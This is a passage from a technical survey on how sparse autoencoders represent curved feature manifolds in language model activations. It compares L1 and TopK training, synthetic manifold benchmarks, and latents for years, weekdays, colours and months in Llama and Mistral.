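The theorem also treats one manifold at a time. An input that combines several manifolds needs a basis for each, and applying the same argument to the whole input means counting all of those latents together. With 64 active latents, the overlap between any two directions would have to stay below 1/127, or about 0.008. The Welch bound implies that any 32,768 directions in 4,096 dimensions include a pair with an overlap of at least about 0.015, so no dictionary of that size can meet the condition. The theorem therefore does not guarantee capture for the inputs a real autoencoder receives, which combine many manifolds. Capture may still occur, because the condition is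 sufficient but not necessary, and sparse recovery often works well beyond such worst-case limits.

### When too few latents may be active

Capture needs a code with room for $m$ active latents. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate what happens with less room. They take an input that contains only one concept, at a fixed distance $t$ from the origin, and allow at most $k$ latents to be active. They then ask how many directions $N$ the dictionary needs if every point is to lie within $\varepsilon$ of the span of some $k$ of them. For $k<m$ and a small enough $\varepsilon$, the answer is at least

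$$N \;\ge\; C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(m-k)/k},$$

where the constant $C$ depends on $m$, on $k$ and on how much of the sphere of radius $t$ the concept fills. At $k=m$ the requirement collapses, because $m$ basis directions reconstruct every point with no error.

The proof compares areas. The points on the sphere that lie within $\varepsilon$ of a given $k$-dimensional span form a band whose area is at most a constant times $(\varepsilon/t)^{m-k}$. There are at most $kN^k$ ways to choose up to $k$ of the $N$ directions, so there are at most that many bands. For the bands to cover the concept's region of the sphere, $N^k(\varepsilon/t)^{m-k}$ must be at least a fixed constant. Taking the $k$-th root gives the bound.

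For $k=1$, one can compute the areas exactly. The table shows an independent calculation for a concept that fills the whole sphere.

| Concept | $m$ | At least, for $\varepsilon=t/10$ | At least, for $\varepsilon=t/100$ | With $m$ latents active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 16 | 158 | 2 |
| Ordinary sphere | 3 | 200 | 20,000 | 3 |
| Sphere in four dimensions | 4 | 2,350 | 2.4 million | 4 |

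These counts assume that coefficients can be positive or negative. Latents that cannot go negative need about twice as many directions when only one is active. For the circle at $\varepsilon=t/10$ they need 32, which matches the worst-case error of $\sin(\pi/N)$ derived earlier. When $m$ are active, they need at most $2m$ directions, as in the circle example.

The bound grows much more slowly with the required accuracy when a second latent is active. On the ordinary sphere, a tenfold increase in accuracy multiplies the bound by 100 with one active latent, but by only about 3 with two. For the sphere in four dimensions, the factors are 1,000 with one active latent, 10 with two and about 2 with three.

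The bound assumes that the concept fills at least a small cap of the sphere in its flat space. A circle and an ordinary sphere both do, but the Clifford torus does not, because it is a two-dimensional surface inside a three-dimensional sphere. Neither does a loop that weaves through a third dimension, as the weekday loop in Mistral 7B seems to. For such manifolds, when only one latent may be active, the number of directions grows roughly as $(t/\varepsilon)^q$, with the intrinsic dimension $q$ in place of $m-1$. Tiling a weaving weekday loop therefore takes about as many directions as tiling a circle, although capturing it takes one more latent.

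Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to inputs with noise and several concepts. If at most $s$ concepts are present, their subspaces overlap by at most $\mu$, and the noise has norm at most $\eta$, then the bound holds with $\varepsilon$ replaced by $\varepsilon+\eta+\mu s t$. With four concepts and an overlap of 0.05, the last term is $0.2t$, so the bound stops rising once the required error is well below a fifth of the radius.

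This version also requires that the autoencoder use fewer than $m$ latents on the entire input. Practical budgets are much larger. An autoencoder with 64 active latents could give 21 three-dimensional manifolds a full basis at the same time. The covering bound therefore explains why a very tight budget forces tiling, but at ordinary budgets it applies only if other concepts use so many latents that fewer than $m$ are left for the manifold. Tiling that occurs when at least $m$ latents are available must have another cause.

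### Why an L1 penalty favours extra directions

An L1 penalty is one such cause. It grows with the sum of the activations, and representing a point that lies between the axes of a basis requires a larger sum than using a single latent that points at it. For a point on the unit circle halfway between two perpendicular directions, the basis requires an activation of 0.71 on each, or 1.41 in total, while the single latent requires an activation of 1.

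The full cost on the circle is easy to calculate. Let $N$ latents sit at equal angles, with the two nearest to each point active, so that the reconstruction is exact. If the point lies at an angle $\delta$ from the first of the two, their activations add up to

$$\frac{\cos(\delta-\pi/N)}{\cos(\pi/N)} .$$

The cost is 1 when the point lies on a latent's own direction, and it peaks halfway to the next. Averaged over the circle, it is

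$$\frac{\tan(\pi/N)}{\pi/N}.$$

| Latents ($N$) | Cost halfway between neighbours | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.414 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 1.082 | 1.055 |
| 24 | 1.009 | 1.006 |

The penalty cannot fall below 1, because directions of length 1 need activations that add up to at least the length of the vector. Going from 4 latents to 8 removes about 80% of the excess above 1, and going to 24 removes most of the rest. This fits the gradual fall in loss that Michaud and colleagues saw on the circle. Four latents already reconstruct the circle perfectly, so all of the reduction comes from the penalty.

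Redundancy does not reduce the penalty in this way, since the mean penalty in the diluted code described earlier is $4/\pi\approx 1.273$ however many latents there are. The penalty therefore favours narrow latents with little overlap, which is the shattered end of tiling.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. They consider the loss

$$\tfrac12\lVert x-Dz\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1,$$

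where $D$ is the dictionary and $z$ is the best possible code for each input, with coefficients of either sign. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius $t$ in an $m$-dimensional flat space, with $m\ge2$. The dictionary starts as a basis of $m$ perpendicular directions.

For each input, the penalty shrinks every coefficient of the best code towards zero by $\lambda$, so if all of the input's coordinates are larger than $\lambda$ in size, the reconstruction misses by $\lambda$ along every axis. If we add a latent whose direction has length 1 and coordinates $c_1,\dots,c_m$ in this basis, the error along that direction is $\lambda(|c_1|+\dots+|c_m|)$ on inputs whose coordinates have the same signs as the $c_i$. The sum of the $|c_i|$ exceeds 1 unless the direction is a basis axis, so a small activation of the new latent lowers the squared error faster than it raises the penalty.

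The result holds for every new direction in the flat space other than the axes, provided that $0<\lambda<t/\sqrt m$. The average loss falls by at least

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\big(\lVert c\rVert_1-1\big)^2\,P,$$

where $P$ is the probability of an input with matching signs and large enough coordinates. On a unit circle with $\lambda=0.1$ and a new direction on the diagonal, this guarantees a drop of about 0.0002. The guarantee is very cautious. Calculating the loss directly gives a drop of about 0.009, or 8% of the total.

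Dalili and Mahdavi also consider a dictionary of fixed size that consists of the basis and copies of its directions. Rotating a copy by an arbitrarily small angle lowers the loss, so this dictionary is not a local minimum. An optimiser that reached it could lower the loss further by moving towards a more fragmented dictionary.

A real encoder may be unable to achieve these reductions. Dalili and Mahdavi point out that the best possible code gives only a lower bound on the loss of any autoencoder with the same decoder. On the circle, for example, suppose that each latent applies a ReLU to a weighted sum $w_j\cdot x$ with no added constant. Exact reconstruction then requires $\sum_j w_j\cdot d_j=4$, so the lengths of the weight vectors add up to at least 4. Each latent's mean activation is its weight vector's length divided by $\pi$, so the mean total activation is at least $4/\pi$. Four latents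 already achieve this minimum, so adding more does not reduce it.

For a latent to fire only on a small arc, the encoder has to subtract a constant that keeps it inactive elsewhere. The width of the arc also depends on the distance from the centre, so no single constant gives the right arc at every distance. This may be why Michaud and colleagues saw the loss stop improving at about two latents per dimension when the distance varied. If so, a concept that can be faintly or strongly present is less likely to shatter than one with a fixed strength, even under an L1 penalty.

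Dalili and Mahdavi restrict their result to L1 and say that it does not establish the same preference for TopK. TopK does not penalize large activations, so if an encoder can reconstruct a manifold exactly with $m$ latents, further directions cannot lower the error on that manifold. If more latents are active than the input needs, the extra ones can contribute redundantly to the reconstruction without increasing the loss. Bhalla and colleagues describe dilution in similar terms, as a code made of directions but "with the wrong sparsity budget". This plausibly explains how TopK could lead to dilution, though nobody has proved that it must. The objective has the same value for a basis and a redundant code with equal error, so initialization and the course of training may determine which one the autoencoder learns.

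### Why a dictionary of points cannot separate manifolds

A dictionary can also be built from landmark points along a curve, which narrow latents behave much like. Its activations are non-negative and add up to 1, so each reconstruction is a weighted average of a few points. Landmarks that lie densely along a single manifold preserve its shape, but the method fails when two manifolds occur together, as when a sentence mentions both a weekday and a temperature. Each landmark must then stand for a combination, such as Tuesday at 60 degrees, and if ten landmarks would cover each curve alone, the combinations need about a hundred. Bhalla and colleagues prove that no subset of these landmarks traces out either curve. If the manifolds lie in perpendicular subspaces and the landmarks cover the combined shape to within $\varepsilon$, every landmark is at least $\delta-\varepsilon$ away from the first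 manifold, where $\delta$ is the smallest distance from the origin to the second. For two unit circles and $\varepsilon=0.1$, every landmark is at least 0.9 away from both circles. Decoder directions avoid this problem because their activations need not add up to a fixed total. Deleting the temperature latents leaves the weekday's contribution in place, even if the weekday latents shatter their circle.

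### When common manifolds use up the latents

The L1 argument places no limit on the number of latents, but an autoencoder has a fixed number, so a latent used to represent the weekday circle more finely is not available for another concept. Michaud and colleagues model this tradeoff by adapting Ari Brill's 2024 theory of how neural networks allocate capacity.

They assume that each latent serves one concept and that different concepts lie in perpendicular subspaces. The expected loss then splits into a sum over concepts,

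$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i),\qquad \sum_i n_i=N,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that concept $i$ is present, $n_i$ is the number of latents it receives, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on it with that many. Absorption violates the first assumption and real concepts are not exactly perpendicular, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge. They accept both simplifications because training then reduces to deciding how to divide $N$ latents.

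If every concept is a single direction that is either present or absent, one latent represents a concept perfectly and a second adds nothing. The best allocation of $N$ latents is therefore one to each of the $N$ most common concepts, and an autoencoder with twice as many latents finds twice as many concepts.

With manifolds, a concept can keep benefiting from additional latents. Rank the concepts from most to least common and let the frequency of the $i$-th be proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. A larger $\alpha$ means that rare concepts are rarer still. Let the loss on each concept fall as $n_i^{-\beta}$, so that a small $\beta$ means slow improvement over a long range. At the best division, one more latent lowers the total loss by the same amount wherever it goes, and this condition gives

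$$n_i\;\propto\; i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)} .$$

The outcome depends on whether the exponent $(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)$ is above or below 1. Let $D(N)$ be the number of concepts that receive at least one latent.

| Regime | Concepts found, $D(N)$ | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha<\beta$ | proportional to $N$ | proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$ |
| $\beta<\alpha$ | proportional to $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ | proportional to $N^{-\beta}$ |

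When $\alpha<\beta$, refining a common manifold soon becomes less useful than representing a new concept, so most of the added latents go to new concepts. When $\beta<\alpha$, common manifolds keep a fixed share of the latents as the autoencoder grows, and $D(N)/N$ falls towards zero. For example, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, ten times as many latents represent only about five times as many concepts, and the most common manifold takes up about a third of all latents.

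A single manifold can take up most of an autoencoder's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated an autoencoder on data where the most common concept was a manifold and every other concept was a single direction, with $\alpha=0.5$. When $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, an autoencoder with 100 million latents learned only 3 million concepts, and the other 97 million latents went to the manifold.

A short calculation shows how the balance can settle there. An extra latent on the manifold lowers the loss in proportion to $\beta n^{-(1+\beta)}$, which is about $2\times10^{-10}$ when $\beta=0.05$ and the manifold already has 97 million latents. Giving the latent to the $i$-th concept instead lowers the loss in proportion to $i^{-1.5}$. This falls to the same value at about the 2.9-millionth concept. For rarer concepts, adding the latent to the manifold lowers the loss more, though only slightly,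 because the manifold is so much more common.

Michaud and colleagues do not claim that real autoencoders are in this regime, since neither exponent is known. They estimated $\alpha$ from Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, by ranking latents by how often they activate. On logarithmic scales, frequency fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, from which they infer that $\alpha$ is roughly 0.5 to 0.7. This appears to be a mistake, because under their own formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, which puts $\alpha$ between about −0.43 and −0.26. Any positive $\beta$ is larger than that, so taken at face value these frequencies suggest the harmless regime. The evidence is weak either way, because absorption and tiling change how often latents activate. They also give a second estimate, which they call highly speculative, using exponents between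 0.07 and 0.34 from the scaling laws of language models.

The circle calculation gives some guidance on $\beta$. The mean L1 penalty on the circle exceeds its minimum by about $\pi^2/(3N^2)$, so the benefit of one more latent shrinks as $1/N^3$, as it would with $\beta=2$. On a hollow sphere with $q$ intrinsic dimensions, the distance between neighbouring latents shrinks as $N^{-1/q}$, and the same reasoning suggests $\beta\approx 2/q$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, only spheres with more than four intrinsic dimensions would absorb latents without limit. This rough estimate assumes the best possible codes, but it agrees in direction with the training runs of Michaud and colleagues, who measured a $\beta$ of only about 0.05 on hollow spheres of dimension 6 to 8.

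On these estimates, a circle of weekdays or a curve of years might use a few dozen latents, but would not use up most of a large dictionary. The worrying case is a common concept with many intrinsic dimensions and nearly constant strength. Michaud and colleagues think varying strength is more realistic, and that the early plateau it produces is probably the strongest argument against harmful scaling. They leave open what happens when a manifold of low intrinsic dimension curves through many further dimensions, as Modell and colleagues suggest real manifolds do.

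## Tests on artificial data with known manifolds

On artificial data, the experimenter knows where every manifold lies, which nobody knows for a language model. The data must contain curves for these tests. The benchmark *SynthSAEBench* has large-scale data with correlated and hierarchical features, but it is built so that the linear representation hypothesis holds. Bhalla and colleagues built their artificial data from curved shapes.

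### Forty-eight manifolds in 128 dimensions

The benchmark has eight types of shape, each in six variants.

| Shape | $q$ | $m$ | What differs between variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line segment | 1 | 1 | length |
| Circle | 1 | 2 | radius |
| Flat disc | 2 | 2 | radius |
| Helix | 1 | 3 | pitch |
| Sphere | 2 | 3 | radius |
| Möbius strip | 2 | 3 | width |
| Swiss roll (a rolled-up sheet) | 2 | 3 | length of the spiral, height |
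| Clifford torus | 2 | 4 | the two radii |

Bhalla and colleagues centre every shape on the origin and scale it so that its root-mean-square distance from the origin is 1. Otherwise the large shapes would dominate the reconstruction error. The scaling also turns the six circles, which start with radii from 0.5 to 3, into the same unit circle. Within each type, the spheres, discs and segments also become identical, so the 48 manifolds have at most 28 distinct shapes, though each manifold has its own randomly oriented subspace.

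They make each sample by choosing four of the 48 manifolds at random, summing a random point from each, and adding a little noise. They train on two million samples and evaluate on one million, so each manifold appears in about 83,000 evaluation samples. The autoencoders use TopK with 512 latents and budgets $k$ of 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 14, 16, 20 and 25. The encoder is linear, with no bias term. The loss is the absolute reconstruction error plus a term that revives dead latents, so it doesn't penalise large activations.

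The subspace dimensions in the table average 2.625, so four manifolds need about 10.5 active latents for each to have a full basis, ranging from 4 for four segments to 16 for four tori. All 48 manifolds together span 126 dimensions. The dictionary's 512 latents are enough to hold a basis for every manifold, even if the positive and negative halves of each axis use separate latents, which would take 252.

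The total of 126 is also just below the 128 dimensions available. Randomly oriented subspaces that fit within the available dimensions almost never share a direction, so a linear encoder could in principle separate all 48 manifolds exactly. This is easier than the problem in a language model, which probably represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

### What the three measures record

*Restricted R²* tests whether a manifold meets the definition of capture. For each manifold, the procedure selects the decoder direction that accounts for the most variance, removes that component from the points, and repeats on what remains until it has selected $n$ latents. It then sets all other latents to zero and computes how much of the manifold's variance the selected latents reconstruct with the autoencoder's own activations. A score near 1 at $n=m$ indicates capture.

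*Support size* is the number of latents that are active on at least 10% of the manifold's points, after discarding very weak activations. *Receptive-field spread* is the average distance between the points where a latent is active, divided by the average distance between points on the whole manifold. It is near 0 for a latent active only in one small cluster and near 1 for one active everywhere. Bhalla and colleagues take the median spread over the latents counted in the support size.

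The ideal codes described earlier for the unit circle show how these measures behave. The values below come from an independent calculation for a circle with no other manifold present.

| Code | Latents | Restricted R² at $n=2$ | Support size | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two axes with signed activations | 2 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Positive and negative half-axes | 4 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Overlapping half-circles | 8 | 0.38 | 8 | 0.7 |
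| Overlapping half-circles | 24 | 0.15 | 24 | 0.7 |
| Separate patches | 4 | 0.41 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Separate patches | 8 | 0.24 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Separate patches | 24 | 0.08 | 0 | none counted |

Two latents can reach a restricted R² of 1 only if their activations can be negative, which these autoencoders do not allow. The four half-axes reconstruct the circle perfectly but score 0.50, because any two of them account for only half of the variance. Keeping all four latents would raise the score to 1, but the selection procedure may not find the other two. After it picks the latent pointing right, it removes the whole horizontal component, including the half that only the latent pointing left reconstructs, so the left latent appears to have nothing left to explain. A restricted R² well below 1 at $n=m$ is therefore weak evidence against capture in the looser sense that allows $2m$ latents.

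Support size can miss fine shattering because of its 10% cut-off. If patches do not overlap, at most ten latents can each cover 10% of a manifold, and with 24 equal patches the count is zero. The cut-off excludes latents devoted to other manifolds, because when one manifold is present, any particular other manifold is present in only 3 of 47 cases, or about 6%.

### Three regimes as the budget grows

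Bhalla and colleagues report that the autoencoders pass through all three regimes as $k$ rises, from shattering to capture to dilution. In the dilution regime, at $k=25$, TopK activates more than 14 latents beyond what four bases need for an average sample. Several latents then cover the same part of a manifold, and the groups visible in the couplings break up.

The results for small $k$ are harder to reconcile with the definitions. Goodfire's account of the experiment, in which every point has a unique feature, fits the definition of shattering. But the coupling matrices show latents serving several manifolds at once, and the groups are faint. Mutual exclusion should instead produce strong negative couplings within each manifold, and Bhalla and colleagues themselves argue that these would form clear groups once the sign is ignored.

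At $k=3$ there are fewer active latents than manifolds, so some manifolds must share latents unless the autoencoder leaves one out. At $k=4$ sharing is avoidable, at least for circles, because the dictionary has about ten latents per manifold, and ten evenly spaced latents with one active at a time would reconstruct 97% of a circle's variance. The results at small budgets are better described as a shortage of active latents than as shattering.

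In the middle of the range, the two main pieces of evidence for capture peak at different budgets. Restricted R² is highest near $k=4$, while clean groups appear in the couplings at about $k=8$ to $16$. A budget of 4 gives each manifold one active latent on average, and one latent can span a line segment but not a circle or a torus.

The early peak in restricted R² may come from a few broad latents per manifold. Restricted R² is high when a few latents carry most of the reconstruction, and a small budget encourages this even where the full reconstruction is poor. In the table, four separate patches score 0.41 with two latents kept, which is higher than the score for the eight overlapping half-circles, although the half-circles reconstruct the circle exactly and the patches miss 18% of its variance.

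Capture is more plausible in the range from 8 to 16, which includes the 10.5 active latents that four bases need. Clean groups show only which latents belong together, and a shattered manifold should also produce them, so evidence of capture would also require the groups to be small. A single value of $k$ can produce more than one regime because TopK keeps the same number of latents on every sample. With $k=10$, a sample containing four tori has six latents too few for full bases, while one containing four segments has six more than it needs.

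### Hollow and filled spheres

Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on one artificial manifold at a time, so all the latents were available to represent it. Besides the circle, they used higher-dimensional spheres that were either hollow, with every point at distance 1 from the centre, or filled, with distances between 0.5 and 2 representing the concept's strength. Their main runs used ReLU with an L1 penalty of $\lambda=0.1$ and lasted 12,000 steps of 2,048 points each.

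On the hollow spheres, the loss kept falling as the number of latents grew. For dimensions 6 to 8, the exponent measured between 100 and 10,000 latents was $\beta\approx0.05$, which means that a hundred times as many latents lower the loss by only about 21%. On the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss had still not levelled off at 10,000 latents.

The loss function limits how much tiling can help. For a point at distance 1 from the origin, no code can bring the loss below 0.0975, which a single latent achieves by pointing straight at the input with an activation of 0.95. An independent calculation puts the loss of a basis of half-axes, with the activations that minimise it, at about 0.12 on a circle and 0.21 on a hollow sphere in eight dimensions. Tiling can therefore remove at most a fifth of the loss on the circle and a little over half on the sphere. It can reduce the loss more on higher-dimensional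 spheres, but covering them takes far more latents. The power law must eventually flatten, since the loss cannot fall below 0.0975.

On the filled spheres, by contrast, the loss levelled off at about $2m$ latents, the number needed for a basis of half-axes. In eight dimensions, adding variation in strength reduced the number of useful latents from thousands to about sixteen.

### A budget that runs short

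The experiments on spheres used penalties and thresholds. Dalili and Mahdavi provide the clearest test of how the budget matters for TopK. They generated 768-dimensional activations from 256 features, with four present in each input. The features' subspaces had between 1 and 16 dimensions, and all features had the same expected squared norm. The TopK autoencoders had 4,096 latents and a budget of either 64 or 32.

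For each feature, Dalili and Mahdavi took the inputs that contain it and projected every latent's contribution onto the feature's subspace. They then counted how many latents account for 90% of the summed squared lengths of these projections. If a feature had exactly $2m$ latents contributing equally, the count would be 90% of $2m$, rounded up. The second column gives this prediction, calculated independently, and the others give averages over three training runs.

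| $m$ | Predicted for half-axes | Latents at $k=64$ | Variance explained | Latents at $k=32$ | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 99.5% | 2.0 | 99.6% |
| 4 | 8 | 8.1 | 98.1% | 8.0 | 98.5% |
| 8 | 15 | 17.9 | 96.6% | 15.0 | 96.7% |
| 12 | 22 | 25.9 | 94.6% | 22.7 | 94.3% |
| 16 | 29 | 31.8 | 92.6% | 646.8 | 47.1% |

The counts at $k=32$ match the prediction almost exactly up to 12 dimensions. A one-dimensional feature takes two latents, as expected if the feature runs in both directions from the origin and activations cannot be negative. At $k=64$, the larger features use about three more latents than predicted, which may be mild dilution. The raw counts at $k=64$ are close to $2m$ throughout, which is also where the loss on filled spheres levelled off.

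The pattern may be partly due to the size of the dictionary. If the 256 features are spread evenly over the range of dimensions, a complete set of half-axes for all of them takes between 4,200 and 4,400 latents, slightly more than the 4,096 available, which would leave none for tiling. The counts show that TopK can find something close to a basis of half-axes, but not whether it would still do so with many more latents.

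By the time the count jumps to 646.8, the reconstruction has largely failed, with less than half of the variance explained, so the jump is not clear evidence of large-scale shattering. The count is also nearly a sixth of the dictionary, so at most six features could be tiled by separate sets of latents. If more than six features have 16 dimensions, as an even spread would imply, they must share latents, as the manifolds of Bhalla and colleagues do at small budgets.

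Much of the count may come from latents that serve other features. A randomly chosen direction has on average 16/768, or about 2%, of its squared length inside a given 16-dimensional subspace, so the three other features in an input add stray contributions of about 6% of the feature's own squared norm. At $k=64$ the 90% cut-off excludes these. At $k=32$ the feature's own latents reconstruct only about half of the feature, so the stray part rises to roughly 12% of the total, and reaching 90% requires counting some of it. Even a small part can add hundreds of latents to the count because the stray contributions are spread over thousands. This estimate is rough, but it is a reason to trust the fall in explained variance more than the count of 646.8.

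An average input has four features averaging about eight dimensions, so full bases for all of them require about 33 active latents, close to the budget of 32. When there are too few latents, the highest-dimensional features are the ones left without full bases, probably because TopK keeps the largest activations. All features have the same expected norm, so a 16-dimensional feature has smaller coordinates, typically 0.25 in size compared with 0.5 for a four-dimensional feature, and TopK is more likely to drop them.

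### Why varying strength may prevent tiling

Under an L1 penalty, extra directions would still help an ideal encoder at all of these radii, so the plateau on filled spheres must come from a limitation of the trained encoder.

The cause is probably the ReLU latent's fixed threshold, which makes the latent cover a different arc at each radius. Suppose eight latents are evenly spaced on a disc, and each one's threshold is set so that it covers 45 degrees on either side of its direction at radius 1.

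| Radius | Half-width of each latent's arc | Average number active |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | inactive | 0 |
| 0.75 | 19° | 0.9 |
| 1 | 45° | 2 |
| 2 | 69° | 3.1 |

The tiling that works at radius 1 misses points at small radii and covers points at large radii redundantly. With a threshold of zero, each latent covers the same angle at every radius, but it then covers half of the disc, which gains nothing over four half-axes. This would explain a plateau at $2m$ for ReLU, and JumpReLU should behave the same way because it also uses fixed thresholds. This explanation is an inference from the geometry, since Michaud and colleagues report the plateau without testing its cause.

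TopK may avoid this limit because it selects latents by rank. If the encoder has no bias, halving the input halves every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so a latent can be active on the same narrow wedge from the centre of the disc to its edge. This may fail when the input contains more than one concept. If a faint weekday appears with a strong temperature, the temperature's latents may score higher and leave the weekday's outside the top $k$.

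TopK autoencoders can tile a disc, but they have no activation penalty for tiling to reduce. Still, they seem to tile hollow shapes even when the budget does not force them to. Dalili and Mahdavi also trained TopK autoencoders with 256 latents, four of them active, on a circle, a sphere and a helix with 5% noise. None of these shapes needs more than three dimensions, but the latents responded to local regions. The localised activation profiles on the circle and helix are better evidence of tiling than the pictures, which colour each point by its best-aligned latent and would show patches even if the latents represented half-axes. The dictionary had latents to spare here, which may explain why the result differs from the $2m$ pattern in their larger experiment.

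*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) reports a related failure on data drawn from several flat subspaces. TopK did not find a consistent set of active latents within each subspace, although flat subspaces are the easiest case for capture. Its budget of active latents equaled the dimension of the largest subspace, so it had more than it needed for any smaller ones. Some inconsistency is also expected from a good solution, because a code built from half-axes switches latents whenever a coordinate changes sign.

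No published direct comparison of TopK on hollow and filled shapes has turned up. The benchmark of Bhalla and colleagues could be used for one, since its circles and flat discs both have $m=2$ and the same average size after scaling, but only the discs vary in radius. If tiling fails because of fixed thresholds, TopK should divide the discs into wedges about as readily as it divides the circles into arcs, while ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders trained on the same data should tile only the circles.

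## What sparse autoencoders trained on real models do

Researchers have no list of a language model's true manifolds to score an autoencoder against, but they can record which latents are active on prompts where mainly one concept varies, such as the year.

### Twenty-five autoencoders on one layer of Llama

Bhalla and colleagues did this for the nine concepts in their collection. They trained autoencoders on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using activations from 500 million tokens of The Pile, a public text dataset. The autoencoders had 32,768 or 65,536 latents and used five rules to keep the code sparse. Apart from the L1 versions, each had a budget of 64, 128 or 256 active latents.

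| Type | How it limits active latents | Trained | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | L1 penalty | 5 | 84.1–96.1% |
| JumpReLU | a learned threshold for each latent | 6 | 84.1–87.9% |
| TopK | the $k$ largest on each input | 5 | 84.5–86.2% |
| BatchTopK | $k$ per input on average across a batch | 4 | 84.9–88.3% |
| Matryoshka | as BatchTopK, with nested groups of latents that must each reconstruct the input | 5 | 84.7–88.7% |

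The analysis includes only the 16 of 25 autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance. The cut-off makes little difference to quality, because all but one of the 25 fall between 84.1% and 88.7%. The exception, an L1 autoencoder at 96.1%, has the strongest penalty of the group. A stronger penalty normally makes reconstruction worse, so this autoencoder may be far less sparse than the others.

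Bhalla and colleagues then repeated the restricted R² test from their artificial benchmark. The variance explained, averaged over concepts and autoencoders, keeps rising well beyond $m$ latents before it levels off. They conclude that the autoencoders dilute the manifolds. Goodfire later described the result similarly, saying that the autoencoders fragment a manifold's geometry across many redundant latents but don't lose it.

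A shortage of active latents is unlikely to cause the late plateau, since the budgets are at least 64. The plateau is evidence against strict capture, but it is weaker evidence for dilution in particular, because a shattered manifold also needs many latents, and a basis of half-axes needs $2m$. Some of the extra latents may also be unrelated to the concept. The weekday prompts combine each day with 60 clock times, so latents that represent the hour help explain the variance, and the plateau comes at a larger number of latents.

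The value of $m$ is an estimate, because the leading principal components can omit directions in which a curve bends. If the weekday loop spans five dimensions but $m$ is estimated as 2, an autoencoder that captured the loop perfectly would still appear to use more features than it needs.

Averaging over the five types also hides any difference between L1 and TopK, though the theory suggests there should be one. Plotting the two separately, at similar numbers of active latents, would show whether the difference appears in real training.

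The nine concepts are hand-picked, and most are quantities with an obvious order. All the measurements come from one layer of one model. They show how autoencoders represent ages and temperatures in Llama, but they can't show what share of the 32,768 latents belongs to any manifold.

### Latents for years, weekdays and colours

Bhalla and colleagues plotted the activations of each autoencoder's top ten latents against the year. The activations rise and fall smoothly, and those of neighbouring latents overlap. In most of the autoencoders, some latents follow the year's final digit and so become active every ten years, while others carry information about the decade.

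A latent that is active in 1957, 1967 and 1977 covers several separate patches of the curve. Its score is a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries, so it can be active every ten years only if the vector contains something that repeats every ten years. Llama 3.1's tokenizer splits numbers into chunks of up to three digits, so 1967 becomes "196" followed by "7". The prompt ends with the year, and Bhalla and colleagues recorded the vector at the last token, "7", so a final-digit latent may simply identify the current token.

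Digit and decade latents together could also form an efficient code. Ten latents for the digits and about 20 for the decades would distinguish all 199 years in the data, with two active at a time. No latent would be redundant, yet the sign test would probably label the group as dilution. The 200 pairs of one digit and one decade can be active together and would count as positive, while the other 235 pairs exclude each other and would count as negative. The average sign is then $(200-235)/435\approx-0.08$, which falls in the dilution range for any threshold above 0.08. This idealised calculation shows that mixed signs can come from two separate variables as well as from redundancy.

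For weekdays, Bhalla and colleagues mapped the region in which each latent dominates. They sampled points throughout the space of the first three principal components and ran the autoencoder on each one. They coloured each point by its most active latent and sized it by reconstruction error, a rough guide to how plausible the point is as a real activation. The maps show latents that are selective for each day. TopK separates the days by angle, whereas the L1 autoencoder separates them with flat boundaries. This difference is consistent with TopK ranking scores and ReLU latents using a fixed threshold.

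The maps are less informative about the circle. Like the pictures of the artificial shapes, they would show regions even if the latents were half-axes. The prompts also end with the day's name, so a latent for Monday could just be a latent for the word "Monday", and a model with seven unrelated day directions would give a similar map.

The colour prompts are a better test because they all end with the word "color". Any selectivity in the latents therefore can't come from differences in the last token, and must come from what the model has computed from the hex code. Bhalla and colleagues again find that individual latents reconstruct local regions, and that many have *mixed selectivity*, meaning they respond to more than one part of the range of hues. This makes the colour results harder to interpret than the weekday results, but they are stronger evidence that autoencoders tile a continuous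 quantity.

### What different autoencoders agree on

If the patches of a tiling can sit anywhere, two autoencoders trained on the same activations may divide a manifold differently. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is one reason repeated training runs learn different latents. They compared the latents of different autoencoders using optimal transport, which matches the members of two collections so that the total distance between matched members is as small as possible. The comparison also included two designs with poorer reconstruction, SpaDE and MFA, which explain about 62% and 55% of the variance.

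| What they compared | Agreement between autoencoders |
|---|---|
| Decoder directions | weak, especially with SpaDE |
| Activations on random inputs | slightly better, with no clear alignment |
| Activations on inputs from one manifold | strong |

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders share the geometry of the manifold but not individual latents. Part of this agreement is unavoidable because, as they point out, an autoencoder that reconstructs a circle well must have activations from which the circle can be rebuilt.

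The strong match is also hard to reconcile with the idea that patches can go anywhere. If two autoencoders placed their patches at unrelated positions, their latents would have different activation profiles on the manifold and should match poorly there too. Something may therefore fix where the patches go, and for weekdays the seven day names are an obvious candidate. In that case, much of the disagreement between autoencoders would have to come from the rest of the dictionary. Running the same comparison on the colour prompts alone, where hue varies more continuously, would distinguish between these explanations.

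### Seventy-seven latents for twelve months

Dalili and Mahdavi studied how a sparse autoencoder represents month names in Mistral-7B. At layer 8, the activations for these names form a ring once the average for each surrounding sentence is subtracted. They selected 77 latents that respond to month names from the ReLU autoencoder that Engels and colleagues had trained for this model. The 12 that contribute most to the representation of months account for only 28% of the selected latents' activation on those tokens.

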